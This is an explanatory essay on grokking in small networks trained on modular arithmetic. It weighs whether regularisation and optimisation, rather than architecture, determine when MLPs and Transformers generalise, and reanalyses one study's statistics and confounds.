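# Is grokking determined by regularisation and optimisation rather than architecture?

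## What is grokking, and what could it mean for one factor to determine it?

Grokking occurs when a neural network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. For thousands of steps, the network gets every training example right but most unseen examples wrong. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. Most research on grokking uses small arithmetic problems, because a run takes minutes and the trained network is simple enough for people to work out what it computes.

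Researchers disagree about what controls the change. The candidates are the architecture (how the network's parts fit together), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts its weights) and regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions). In this literature, regularisation nearly always means weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, concluded that architecture is not the main determinant. Whether they are right depends on their data and on which of several meanings "determine" has here.

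### One run from start to finish

The usual task is modular addition. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1; modulo 97, the numbers wrap round at 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. With a and b each running from 0 to 96, the full table of answers (a + b) mod 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Manir and Rupa used 20% of these for training, which gave them 1,882 pairs and left 7,527 for testing. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so it starts training without any information about the quantities they represent.

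Manir and Rupa's introductory run used a small two-layer network. At each step the optimiser used all 1,882 training pairs to adjust every weight slightly. By step 1,000, training accuracy had reached 100%, while test accuracy was about 19.9%. They call this near chance, although a random guess would be right only about 1% of the time. The network's design probably explains the difference. It adds together its representations of a and b, so (60, 50) and (50, 60) are the same input, and about a fifth of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. Memorisation alone should therefore give a test accuracy of roughly 20%.

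Little changed for thousands of steps after that. Then test accuracy rose sharply, crossed 99% at step 33,000 and eventually settled at about 99.35%. The full 400,000 steps took ten minutes on a laptop's graphics card.

In such a run, the memorisation step is the first at which training accuracy reaches a set threshold, here 99%, and the grokking step is the first at which test accuracy does. The grokking delay is the gap between them, here 32,000 steps. (A later table in the same paper lists what looks like the same run with both events 1,000 steps later, so the delay is the same.) If test accuracy never reaches the threshold before training stops, researchers record that the run did not grok. They repeat each setting with several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices such as its initial weights, because the timing can vary a great deal from seed to seed.

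Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered and named the effect. They trained a small Transformer on part of the table for an operation, such as addition, division or the composition of permutations, and tested it on the rest. Their best-known run was on division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. That run used no weight decay, a setting they chose to show how late generalisation can begin. They also found that the delay was typical of training sets barely large enough for the network to generalise, and that the two accuracy curves stayed closer together with more data.

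Grokking matters for evaluation because a test taken when training looks finished can misjudge what a network will do later. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, reported a similar effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose benchmark scores rose after the loss, or training error, on related text had levelled off. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model before testing it, which makes it unclear how much of the effect came from pretraining.

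### Two networks and two optimisers

The introductory run used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network whose layers each multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then apply a nonlinear function. In Manir and Rupa's version, each number from 0 to 96 has its own embedding, a learned list of values. The network adds the embeddings of a and b, passes the sum through its layers and produces 97 scores, one for each possible answer.

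A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a and b as two separate tokens. Attention passes information between the tokens, using weights that the network computes for each input, and a small MLP then processes each token. Manir and Rupa's Transformer applies these two steps once, averages the two tokens and produces the same 97 scores.

Both optimisers start from the gradient ∇L(θ), which points in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, and move the weights θ the other way. The learning rate η sets the size of the move and λ the strength of weight decay. SGD with momentum moves along a running sum b of past gradients, in which μ sets how much of the old sum carries over. The documentation for PyTorch's *SGD*, part of a widely used software library, gives this rule:

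g ← ∇L(θ) + λθ

b ← μb + g

θ ← θ − ηb

AdamW keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other. A weight with consistently large gradients therefore takes smaller steps than it would under SGD, relative to the rest. The rule in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* is:

g ← ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ − ηλθ

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

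θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The difference that matters for grokking is where λ comes in. SGD adds λθ to the gradient, so the pull towards zero passes through the momentum sum with everything else. AdamW subtracts ηλθ on a line of its own, outside both the averaging and the rescaling. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced this separation. They proved that for plain SGD it makes no difference whether one shrinks the weights directly or adds a suitably scaled λθ to the gradient. In Adam, AdamW's predecessor, it does make a difference: a λθ inside the gradient gets divided by √v̂ too, so the weights with the largest gradients shrink least. (Their own version of AdamW does not multiply λ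 by the base learning rate. PyTorch's does.)

A value of λ therefore means little without its optimiser and learning rate. Manir and Rupa's default λ is 0.002 for MLPs under SGD and 1.0 for Transformers under AdamW. The values differ 500-fold, but decay shrinks the weights only about five times faster per step under AdamW. With η = 0.001, AdamW's decay shrinks them by 0.1% a step. Under SGD, η is 0.01 and momentum of 0.9 amplifies the steady pull of decay up to about tenfold, so the shrinkage comes to 0.01 × 0.002 × 10, or 0.02% a step.

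### What a grokked network computes

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer Transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, and found that it used what is now known as the Fourier solution. The embedding maps each number a to a point on a circle, (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers a and b then amounts to adding their angles, which the middle of the network does using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the correct sum. A single wave also gives some wrong answers almost as high a score, but which ones depends on the frequency. The network therefore adds up waves at five frequencies, whose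 peaks coincide only at the right answer. Removing those five frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The same team also tracked the solution during training and found that, after memorising the training pairs, the network built up the Fourier mechanism gradually while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been masking the mechanism. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar three-stage account for two-layer MLPs, in which competition between lowering the loss and shrinking the weights drives the stages. They add that the initial weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron.

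### Whether, when and which

A factor may "determine" grokking in the sense that it decides whether a run groks at all. In practice, this always means whether the run groks before training stops. Power and colleagues normally stopped at 100,000 steps, but they raised the limit to a million for their division run, which became the most famous example of grokking. The run had barely started to generalise by step 100,000, so under the usual limit it would have been counted as a failure.

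Both regularisation and architecture can matter in this sense. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small networks on a simple task with strings of 1s and 0s. As weight decay increased, the networks went from only memorising, to grokking, to generalising without a delay, and finally to learning nothing. On modular addition, however, a one-layer MLP failed to generalise even with weight decay. It succeeded only after they changed its architecture by rewriting at least one of its weight matrices as a product of two matrices.

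The claim may instead be about when the jump comes, among runs that do grok. The delay measures this, but it depends on the training budget. Manir and Rupa exclude runs that did not grok from their average delays and report them separately. A setting whose slowest runs reach the limit before grokking can therefore look faster than it is.

The last possibility is that the factor determines which solution the network finds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 59. The standard one added angles as above, a method they call the Clock. In the other they held attention constant, which made it in effect an MLP. It learned to take the midpoint of the two positions on the circle and work out which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in, a method they call the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply a function of a by a function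 of b, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple layers compute easily. Its scores are multiplied by an extra |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so at any one frequency they are weak for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other, and the network uses several frequencies to compensate.

So architecture does seem to influence which solution appears, though how much depends on how finely the solutions are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents Clock and Pizza networks as two versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single one out. At a still coarser level, Manir and Rupa found that a few frequencies dominated the embeddings of both MLPs and Transformers, with the top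 five holding about 75% of the Fourier energy in the MLPs and 98.5% in the Transformer.

### Confounds and interactions

Whichever of these one asks about, an experiment has to separate the factors, and with architecture and optimiser that takes four combinations. Suppose that all four had been run, with these average delays (the numbers are invented):

| | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
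| MLP | 40,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Transformer | 160,000 steps | 40,000 steps |

In this example, the Transformer takes four times as long as the MLP under either optimiser, and AdamW is four times as fast as SGD. Someone who tried only the MLP with SGD and the Transformer with AdamW would therefore see 40,000 steps both times, and might conclude that architecture makes no difference. The optimiser is a confound in that comparison, which means it changes along with the factor being tested, so their effects can't be separated. A confound can just as easily produce a difference between two architectures when architecture itself has no effect.

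Manir and Rupa compared only those two combinations. They chose each optimiser to suit its network and tuned the weight decay for each, but tuning is no substitute for testing the other two combinations. They acknowledge this in their limitations: "fully isolating architecture from optimization is an open challenge."

If we change one invented number so that the Transformer with AdamW takes 10,000 steps, architecture makes a fourfold difference under SGD and none under AdamW. How much architecture matters now depends on the optimiser. This dependence is called an interaction, and it would remain even if someone had run all four combinations perfectly.

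Such interactions can be large in practice. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that the weight decay at which grokking sets in varied about tenfold across five architecture configurations. It was about 0.016 for a four-layer Transformer. A four-layer MLP grokked on none of its ten seeds at weight decays below 0.05, and on all ten at 0.07. Architecture would therefore look decisive if these two networks were compared at a weight decay of 0.03, but the difference in whether they grok may well disappear at 0.07.

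## Do Transformers and plain feedforward networks still differ when each is tuned?

In March 2026, Manir and Rupa argued that differences in training mostly explain the common claim that Transformers take longer to grok than MLPs. They say earlier comparisons gave one network a less suitable optimiser or weight decay than the other, and that the difference in delay largely disappears when each has settings that suit it. In their strongest wording, "grokking dynamics are not primarily determined by architecture". Weight decay, by contrast, has a very large effect. With one of their MLPs, only one seed in three grokked at all at one weight decay setting, after a delay of 388,000 steps. Changing the weight decay alone cut the delay to about 25,000.

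If grokking is determined by regularisation and optimisation rather than architecture, then knowing a small network's weight decay is far more useful for predicting when it will generalise than knowing whether it has attention.

### The three comparisons

The task was again addition modulo 97, with a fifth of the table used for training. Every run used the same split and trained on all the training pairs at every step. Each network was run with five seeds, for up to 600,000 steps each, and both thresholds were 99%.

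The MLP had four layers of 512 units, up from two layers of 256 in the introductory run. GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, followed each layer. The Transformer had a single layer, also 512 wide, with four attention heads running in parallel and an internal MLP of 2,048 units. The MLP used SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The Transformer used AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0.

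Manir and Rupa chose those values in advance. They then tried seven weight decays on the MLP and six on the Transformer, with three seeds each, and picked the value with the shortest average delay for each network (0.001 for the MLP and 5.0 for the Transformer). They ran each network again at its chosen value with five seeds, first on addition and then on multiplication modulo 97. For multiplication, they left out every pair containing a zero, since the product is always zero, which left 9,216 pairs.

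| Task and weight decay | MLP, mean delay ± standard deviation | Transformer, mean delay ± standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, preset | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Addition, chosen for each network | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, chosen for each network | 24,800 ± 3,347 | 35,200 ± 17,470 | 1.42 |

The MLP is faster on average in every comparison, but the size of the gap varies by row. Manir and Rupa's abstract gives only the first ratio, 1.11, and says the gap "largely disappears". Later in the paper, they call the 1.90 ratio their definitive comparison and acknowledge that architecture has "a real, if moderate, effect" on speed. An earlier set of runs had given a ratio of 2.18, which they attribute to poor settings for the Transformer.

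### Where the larger gap comes from

The ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.90 entirely because the MLP's mean fell from 45,600 steps to 26,800, while the Transformer's was 50,800 at both weight decays. Their explanation is that the preset weight decay of 1.0 was a bad choice for the Transformer, but correcting a bad choice should have sped up the Transformer and lowered the ratio.

A weight decay of 5.0 probably looked best for the Transformer because of lucky seeds. Its average delay was 24,000 steps with three seeds, the lowest of the six settings, but 50,800 with five. (If the five included the original three, the other two must have averaged 91,000.) Picking the lowest of several noisy averages tends to select a setting that had lucky seeds, so a new measurement will usually show a longer delay.

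A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose four of the six settings were equally good, each with a true mean of 50,000 steps and a standard deviation of 30,000 (between the two values measured with five seeds). The average of three seeds would then have a standard error of 30,000/√3, or about 17,000 steps. If such averages are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of the four would be near 32,000 on average, and 24,000 or less about a quarter of the time.

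The MLP escaped this problem because its runs vary much less. Its chosen setting averaged 25,333 steps with three seeds and 26,800 with five.

There is good evidence that the MLP was tuned, but little that the Transformer was. A weight decay of 0.5 gave the Transformer 35,333 steps, but on only three of the five seeds, because the other two were not run. The chosen value, 5.0, was the largest tried, so the best value may be higher, whereas the MLP was tested up to values at which it could no longer memorise. For both networks, the tuning covered weight decay but not learning rate.

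### What five seeds can exclude

The ratio of 1.90 rests on ten runs, and the Transformer's delays are widely scattered. Welch's t-test is a reasonable way to check such a difference, because it doesn't assume that the two groups vary equally. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

t = (50,800 − 26,800) / √(38,745²/5 + 6,419²/5) ≈ 24,000 / 17,560 ≈ 1.37

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the five Transformer runs, so the test has only about 4.2 degrees of freedom, and t would have to exceed about 2.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The observed t of 1.37 gives p ≈ 0.24, meaning that if the two networks had the same true mean, about a quarter of such experiments would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

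The networks may still differ in speed. The 95% confidence interval runs from the Transformer being about 24,000 steps faster to about 72,000 steps slower. At the upper end, it would take more than three times as long as the MLP. With this much scatter, the observed gap would have to be about twice as large to be significant. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 24,000 steps would take a little over twenty seeds of each network.

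The near-parity reported in the abstract is no better supported. For the preset comparison, t is about 0.5, and the interval runs from the Transformer taking half as long as the MLP to taking 1.7 times as long. For multiplication, t ≈ 1.3 and p ≈ 0.26. Combining the two tuned comparisons lowers p to about 0.1, which suggests but does not establish a real advantage for the MLP.

Five seeds are enough to detect an effect of weight decay on the MLP's delay. When weight decay doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001, the mean delay fell by 41%, and the same test gives t ≈ 5. This result supports Manir and Rupa's claim about weight decay, at least for MLPs, much more strongly than their comparison supports their claim about architecture.

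The individual runs are worth looking at too. At the preset weight decays the Transformer's delays were 30,000, 32,000, 42,000, 74,000 and 76,000 steps, and the MLP's all fell between 40,000 and 54,000. Two Transformers therefore beat every MLP and two lost to every MLP. If one pairs each Transformer run with each MLP run, the Transformer is slower in 11 of the 25 pairs, faster in 13 and level in one. Its median delay, 42,000 steps, is even slightly shorter than the MLP's 44,000. On multiplication the Transformer is slower in 16 of the 25 pairs. (For the comparison with the ratio of 1.90, the paper gives only means and standard deviations.)

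The Transformer's delays vary more than the MLP's, with a standard deviation four to six times as large in all three comparisons. If the true spreads were equal, a difference this large would have less than a 2% chance of occurring in each comparison, according to an F-test, although that test is unreliable when delays are skewed, as these may be. Manir and Rupa suspect that the cause is "slingshots", in which the loss and the weight norm swing up and down before the network generalises. They take the idea from Thilak and colleagues' 2022 study of adaptive optimisers, which include AdamW. So the scatter may come from the optimiser and have little to do with attention.

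### Two empty cells

The same doubt hangs over every number in the table. Manir and Rupa describe their settings as "matched", but by this they mean that each network had settings considered suitable for it. In all of their experiments, SGD trained every MLP and AdamW trained every Transformer, which leaves two of the four combinations empty:

| | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | tested | not tested |
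| Transformer | not tested | tested |

The true effect of architecture could therefore be larger than 1.90, if AdamW made up for part of it, or zero, if AdamW caused the whole gap. The paper acknowledges this limit and attributes it to each architecture needing its own optimiser and regularisation to train stably.

The networks also differed in the strength of their weight decay. In the preset comparison, decay alone shrank the Transformer's weights by 0.1% a step and the MLP's by about 0.015% after allowing for momentum. With the chosen weight decays, the figures are 0.5% and 0.03%. The Transformer had layer normalisation and a cap on gradient size, which the four-layer MLP lacked. Based on the stated layer sizes, the Transformer had about 3.3 million weights and the MLP about 1.2 million.

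The MLP probably also benefits from adding the embeddings of a and b, which lets it ignore their order. With a nominal training fraction of 20%, the chance that a pair of different numbers appears in the training set in at least one order is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, so the MLP trains on about 36% of the distinct problems. The Transformer learns a separate embedding for each position, so it has to learn from the data that order doesn't matter. Power and colleagues found that networks generalise sooner with more training data, so this difference alone might make the MLP faster. The same would apply to multiplication, where order doesn't matter either.

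This effect comes from how the network is wired, so one can call it architectural. But it has nothing to do with attention, and it disappears if the MLP receives the two embeddings concatenated instead of summed.

### One optimiser for both networks

*Exploring Grokking* (Hu, Zhou and Yu, 2024) compared a Transformer, an MLP and an LSTM on addition modulo 97. An LSTM is an older design that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. When trained on 30% of the addition table, the Transformer fitted its training pairs after about 200 steps but didn't reach 100% accuracy on the rest until step 9,100. The MLP and the LSTM showed no such delay at any training fraction tested.

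Hu and colleagues trained the Transformer using AdamW with a weight decay of 1, but the MLP and LSTM using Adam without weight decay, so their comparison does not show that grokking is specific to Transformers. They say that the missing weight decay may explain the result. Their MLP also had not fully fitted its training data after 20,000 steps, and its training and test accuracy rose together, so it never reached the point where a delay could begin. The LSTM had only 20 hidden units and a learning rate ten times as high, so it adds little to the comparison.

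A cleaner test came in May 2026. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer Transformer and an MLP with two hidden layers on addition modulo 97, both with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and with 40% of the table for training. Their MLP receives the two embeddings end to end, so it has no built-in symmetry. It is also the larger network this time, with about 460,000 weights against 220,000. The median steps at which the networks reached 99% test accuracy were:

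| Weight decay | MLP (4 seeds) | Transformer (3 seeds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,800 | 7,700 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1,420 | 1,400 | 0.99 |

These figures count the steps to grokking from the start of training rather than from memorisation. The difference is probably small, because the Transformer memorised its training pairs in about 200 steps at a weight decay of 1. Changing the architecture at a fixed weight decay altered the time to grokking by a third at most. Raising the weight decay from 0.5 to 2 made the MLP grok about four times as fast and the Transformer five and a half times as fast.

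This is better evidence for Manir and Rupa's conclusion than their own experiment, because only the network differs within each row. But the evidence is still weak. Repeated runs at Truong and colleagues' standard setting varied by about 20%, so a gap of a third between a set of three runs and a set of four could well be chance. If the gap is real, the effect of architecture depends on weight decay, because the gap disappears at the higher value.

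Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the delay from the learning rate, the weight decay and the size of the weights at memorisation, with the same constants for both architectures. On new Transformer runs with other learning rates and weight decays, its average error was 17.7%. Adding the MLP runs raised this only to 18.0%. However, four of the ten runs they used to set the constants were MLPs, so this small increase is weaker evidence that architecture hardly matters than if they had fitted the formula to Transformers alone.

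The MLP again did better on multiplication. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on 30% of the table, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Their main modulus was 165 (3 × 5 × 11), so many of the numbers can't be divided by and the task is less regular than multiplication modulo a prime. They report that the MLP generalised faster than the Transformer and ended up just as accurate, though they give no step counts. They suspect that the MLP doesn't need attention because it receives the concatenated embeddings of a and b.

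These experiments cover MLPs with AdamW and show that an MLP can train well with the Transformer's optimiser. The evidence on Transformers with SGD is weaker. Truong and colleagues tried SGD without momentum on their Transformer, and its training accuracy never rose above 1.9% in 20,000 steps. But they kept the weight decay at 1, a thousand times the value that Manir and Rupa found best for an MLP under SGD. At that strength, the decay's pull on the weights towards zero is much stronger than the gradient, so the failure is very weak evidence about whether a Transformer could grok under SGD with a sensible weight decay.

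Comparing tuned networks can also hide an effect of architecture. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, the weight decay at which grokking set in varied about tenfold between architectures. If each network uses its own best weight decay, the delays no longer reflect that difference, and two networks can grok equally fast even though their architectures need different settings.

### Do the two networks learn the same solution?

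Networks with equal delays could still have learned different solutions, so Manir and Rupa compared the embeddings of one trained network of each kind. Each entry in a number's embedding traces a curve as the number goes from 0 to 96, and that curve is a sum of waves of different frequencies. A wave's energy is its squared size. A network that has learned the Fourier solution should concentrate the energy in a few frequencies.

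| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% |
| MLP with ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% |
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% |

ReLU, a simpler nonlinear function, sets negative values to zero. The two MLPs are about equally concentrated, and the Transformer is much more concentrated than either. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention favours sparse solutions. They add that such solutions may be brittle, which would explain why the Transformer's delays vary so much.

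The optimiser is again a rival explanation. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay removes what the network no longer needs once the Fourier mechanism is in place. With the chosen weight decays, decay shrank the Transformer's weights about 17 times faster per step than the MLP's, so AdamW may have removed more of what was no longer needed. Training an MLP with AdamW would help settle this and would take only minutes.

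The 98.5% figure also slightly overstates the Transformer's result. One of its five frequencies is 0, which is a constant added to the embeddings of all 97 numbers. A constant can't help to tell the numbers apart, so only the other four frequencies carry information about the input. Each row describes a single run, and this Transformer may not be typical, because it grokked after 12,000 steps compared with an average of 50,800 for its setting.

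The paper takes the two frequencies that the MLPs share, 6 and 21, as a sign of a common solution. But both runs used seed 0, so they may well have started from the same embeddings. He and colleagues found that the initial weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron, so if the runs did share their starting embeddings, that could explain the overlap.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a difference. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, they trained MLPs and Transformers with AdamW at the same weight decay of 1. The tasks were addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether the number of negative values among three hidden inputs out of 40 is odd or even. They grouped the activations just before the output layer by correct answer, giving each answer its own cloud of points. The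 output layer can separate the clouds more easily if they are small, if their centres lie in different directions and if they spread out along different directions.

During training, the clouds shrank in both networks. In the MLPs, the centres became more aligned, which makes the clouds harder to separate, while the directions of spread became less aligned, which makes them easier to separate. In the Transformers, the centres became less aligned and the directions of spread more aligned. Chou and colleagues found this pattern on all three tasks.

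Both networks had the same optimiser and weight decay, so the choice between SGD and AdamW can't explain this contrast, though it might explain the one between the embeddings. But the shape of the clouds doesn't identify the algorithm, because two networks could arrange their activations quite differently and still both compute the answer by adding angles.

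## Do depth and activation function matter at a fixed weight decay?

An MLP and a Transformer differ in many ways. Depth and activation function (the nonlinear function between layers) are easier to test, because one can change either in an MLP while keeping the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay the same. Manir and Rupa varied both, and at some weight decays each made more difference than the choice between an MLP and a Transformer.

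### Two, four and eight layers

The depth experiment used addition modulo 97, SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002. Each depth had five seeds and 400,000 steps.

| Layers | Memorised | Grokked | Delays of the runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 |

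Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need "architectural stabilization" to grok. But their eight-layer network was also 512 units wide, while the others were 256, and only it had layer normalisation, a cap on gradient size and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that the signal can bypass the block. They trained no plain eight-layer network, and no four-layer network with any of the additions, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered or whether an eight-layer network needed any of them.

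It doesn't show that eight layers are faster than two, either. The average delay is 33,333 steps for eight layers and 72,000 for two, but these averages leave out the runs that did not grok. With those runs ranked slowest, the median delay is 48,000 steps for eight layers and 32,000 for two.

The comparison between two and four layers is much cleaner, since both networks were plain MLPs of the same width.

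### Failing to memorise and failing to grok

"Did not grok" covers two different failures. All the two-layer and eight-layer runs had fitted their training data by step 2,000, but three of them never generalised within the budget. The four-layer runs have no memorisation step in the table, so they never reached 99% training accuracy. A run that has memorised but not generalised may need more steps or stronger weight decay, while one that can't memorise probably needs weaker weight decay and may not benefit from more steps.

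Manir and Rupa give two incompatible explanations for the four-layer failure. When discussing depth, they suggest that the memorised solution was "too entrenched to escape within budget". But when discussing activation functions, they say that weight decay stopped a network with the same depth, width and settings from memorising at all. The results in the table are consistent only with the second explanation.

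The same failure has occurred in other experiments. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), a weight decay of 0.01 kept the baseline model from memorising on all four tasks, so the experiments used 0.001. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) sorts 7,560 runs of a small MLP by outcome, including "memorization" (the network ends with high training accuracy but low test accuracy), "forgetting" (it fits the training data and later loses the fit) and "no fitting" (it never fits the data). The example of forgetting uses about ten times the weight decay of the grokking example. The example of no fitting uses only slightly more weight decay than the grokking example but twelve times the learning rate, so too high a learning rate can also prevent memorisation.

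In Manir and Rupa's case, weight decay is the likelier cause. The MLP they compared with the Transformer also had four plain layers, and it grokked on all five seeds, so a four-layer MLP can grok without residual connections or layer normalisation. That MLP was twice as wide (512 units), with a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. Any of these three differences could have mattered, but when Manir and Rupa tuned that MLP, they varied only the weight decay. All three seeds grokked at 0.001, and none memorised at 0.002.

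The learning rate is also unlikely to explain the failures because, under SGD, it multiplies both the gradient and the weight decay term. It changes how fast the weights move, but not where the two balance. The failures don't correspond to differences in the decay rate per step either. After allowing for momentum, that rate was 0.02% in the four-layer runs that failed at width 256 and 0.03% in those that grokked at width 512 with a weight decay of 0.001.

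At a weight decay of 0.002, the two-layer network memorised on every seed, while the four-layer networks failed to memorise at both widths. Greater depth therefore appears to lower the maximum weight decay at which a plain MLP can memorise. Depth, an architectural choice, determined whether the network grokked at this weight decay, but lowering the weight decay removed the obstacle.

### Why weight decay can collapse a deep network

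Under SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, showed why depth changes the effect of such a penalty. Their simplest version replaces each layer by a single number b and leaves out the nonlinear functions. A network with D hidden layers then multiplies its input by b a total of D + 1 times, and its loss has the form

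loss = A·b^(2D+2) − B·b^(D+1) + γb² + constant

Here B reflects how well the input predicts the target, γ is the penalty strength, and A is a positive constant. The middle term rewards learning, and the last penalises large weights.

With one hidden layer, both of these terms contain b². If B is larger than γ, the loss falls as b moves away from zero, so the network starts to learn. With two hidden layers, the reward contains b³ while the penalty still contains b². At b = 0.1, b² is 0.01 and b³ is 0.001, and the ratio between them grows as b shrinks. For small enough weights, the penalty is therefore larger than the reward, however small its coefficient. Zero is then a local minimum, which gradient descent can't leave without an outside push. With four hidden layers, the reward contains b⁵, which at b = 0.1 is a thousand times smaller than b². A network whose weights are all zero gives the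 same output for every input, so it can't memorise anything.

A dip at zero does no harm if training starts outside it and a better solution exists. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, worked out when one does, for deep networks without nonlinear functions. Suppose that a network has n weight matrices and one pattern to learn, with the input's variance and its covariance with the target both equal to 1. Zero has the lowest loss once the penalty exceeds

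(n − 2)^(1−2/n) / (n − 1)^(2−2/n)

and the solution that has learned the pattern vanishes altogether above

n(n − 2)^(1−2/n) / (2n − 2)^(2−2/n).

For a few depths, these formulas give:

| Weight matrices | Zero has the lowest loss above | No learned solution above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Manir and Rupa's two-layer MLP has four weight matrices, counting the embedding and the output layer, and their four-layer MLP has six. The linear theory's values don't carry over to these networks, because they have nonlinear activation functions and a different loss, but the direction of the effect agrees with the experiment. Ziyin and Ueda saw the same direction when they trained linear networks, which collapsed at a penalty of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and about 0.15 with two. Ladewig and colleagues found similar jumps in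 networks with nonlinear activation functions when the penalty was strong, but the linear theory no longer described these networks when it was weak.

The collapse of the four-layer runs is still an inference. Manir and Rupa tracked the weight norm only in runs that grokked, and a run would have no memorisation step whether its training accuracy had stuck at 1% or at 98%.

If the networks did collapse, more training would probably not have helped. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) started small linear networks in such dips. The networks escaped only through the randomness of training on a different small batch of examples at each step. One took about 5,500 passes through the data to reach a solution that a randomly initialised network found in about ten. Manir and Rupa used every training pair at every step,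 so their runs had no such randomness.

### Depth in networks with residual connections

Ersoy and Wiesner propose this kind of trapping as a general explanation of grokking, and predict that deeper networks should have longer delays. The best evidence from Transformers goes against this prediction. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained Transformers with 1 to 12 layers and with 16 on addition modulo 113, using AdamW, a fixed weight decay of 1 and ten seeds per depth. Only two of the one-layer runs reached 95% test accuracy within 50,000 steps, compared with at least eight at every greater depth. Successful runs took an average of about 16,700 steps with two layers, 8,200 with six, and between 13,000 and 17,000 with ten or more.

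The gap between one and two layers is unlikely to be due to chance. When Hampton and colleagues reran both depths on five different splits of the data, 8 of 25 one-layer runs and all 25 two-layer runs succeeded. So depth matters at a fixed weight decay here too, but in this case a second layer helps.

Residual connections may explain why these Transformers didn't fail as the four-layer MLP did. The signal can bypass any block, so the shortest route from input to output passes through the same number of weight matrices however many blocks there are. Adding blocks then doesn't strengthen the trap at zero the way adding plain layers does. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) offers some support, reporting that a 48-layer Transformer grokked much as a 2-layer one did and effectively bypassed about 40 of its layers.

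Hampton and colleagues' Transformers had no layer normalisation, so deep networks can grok without it. Residual connections are therefore a good candidate for what helped Manir and Rupa's eight-layer MLP. But AdamW may also have helped the Transformers, since it enlarges the updates to weights whose gradients are small.

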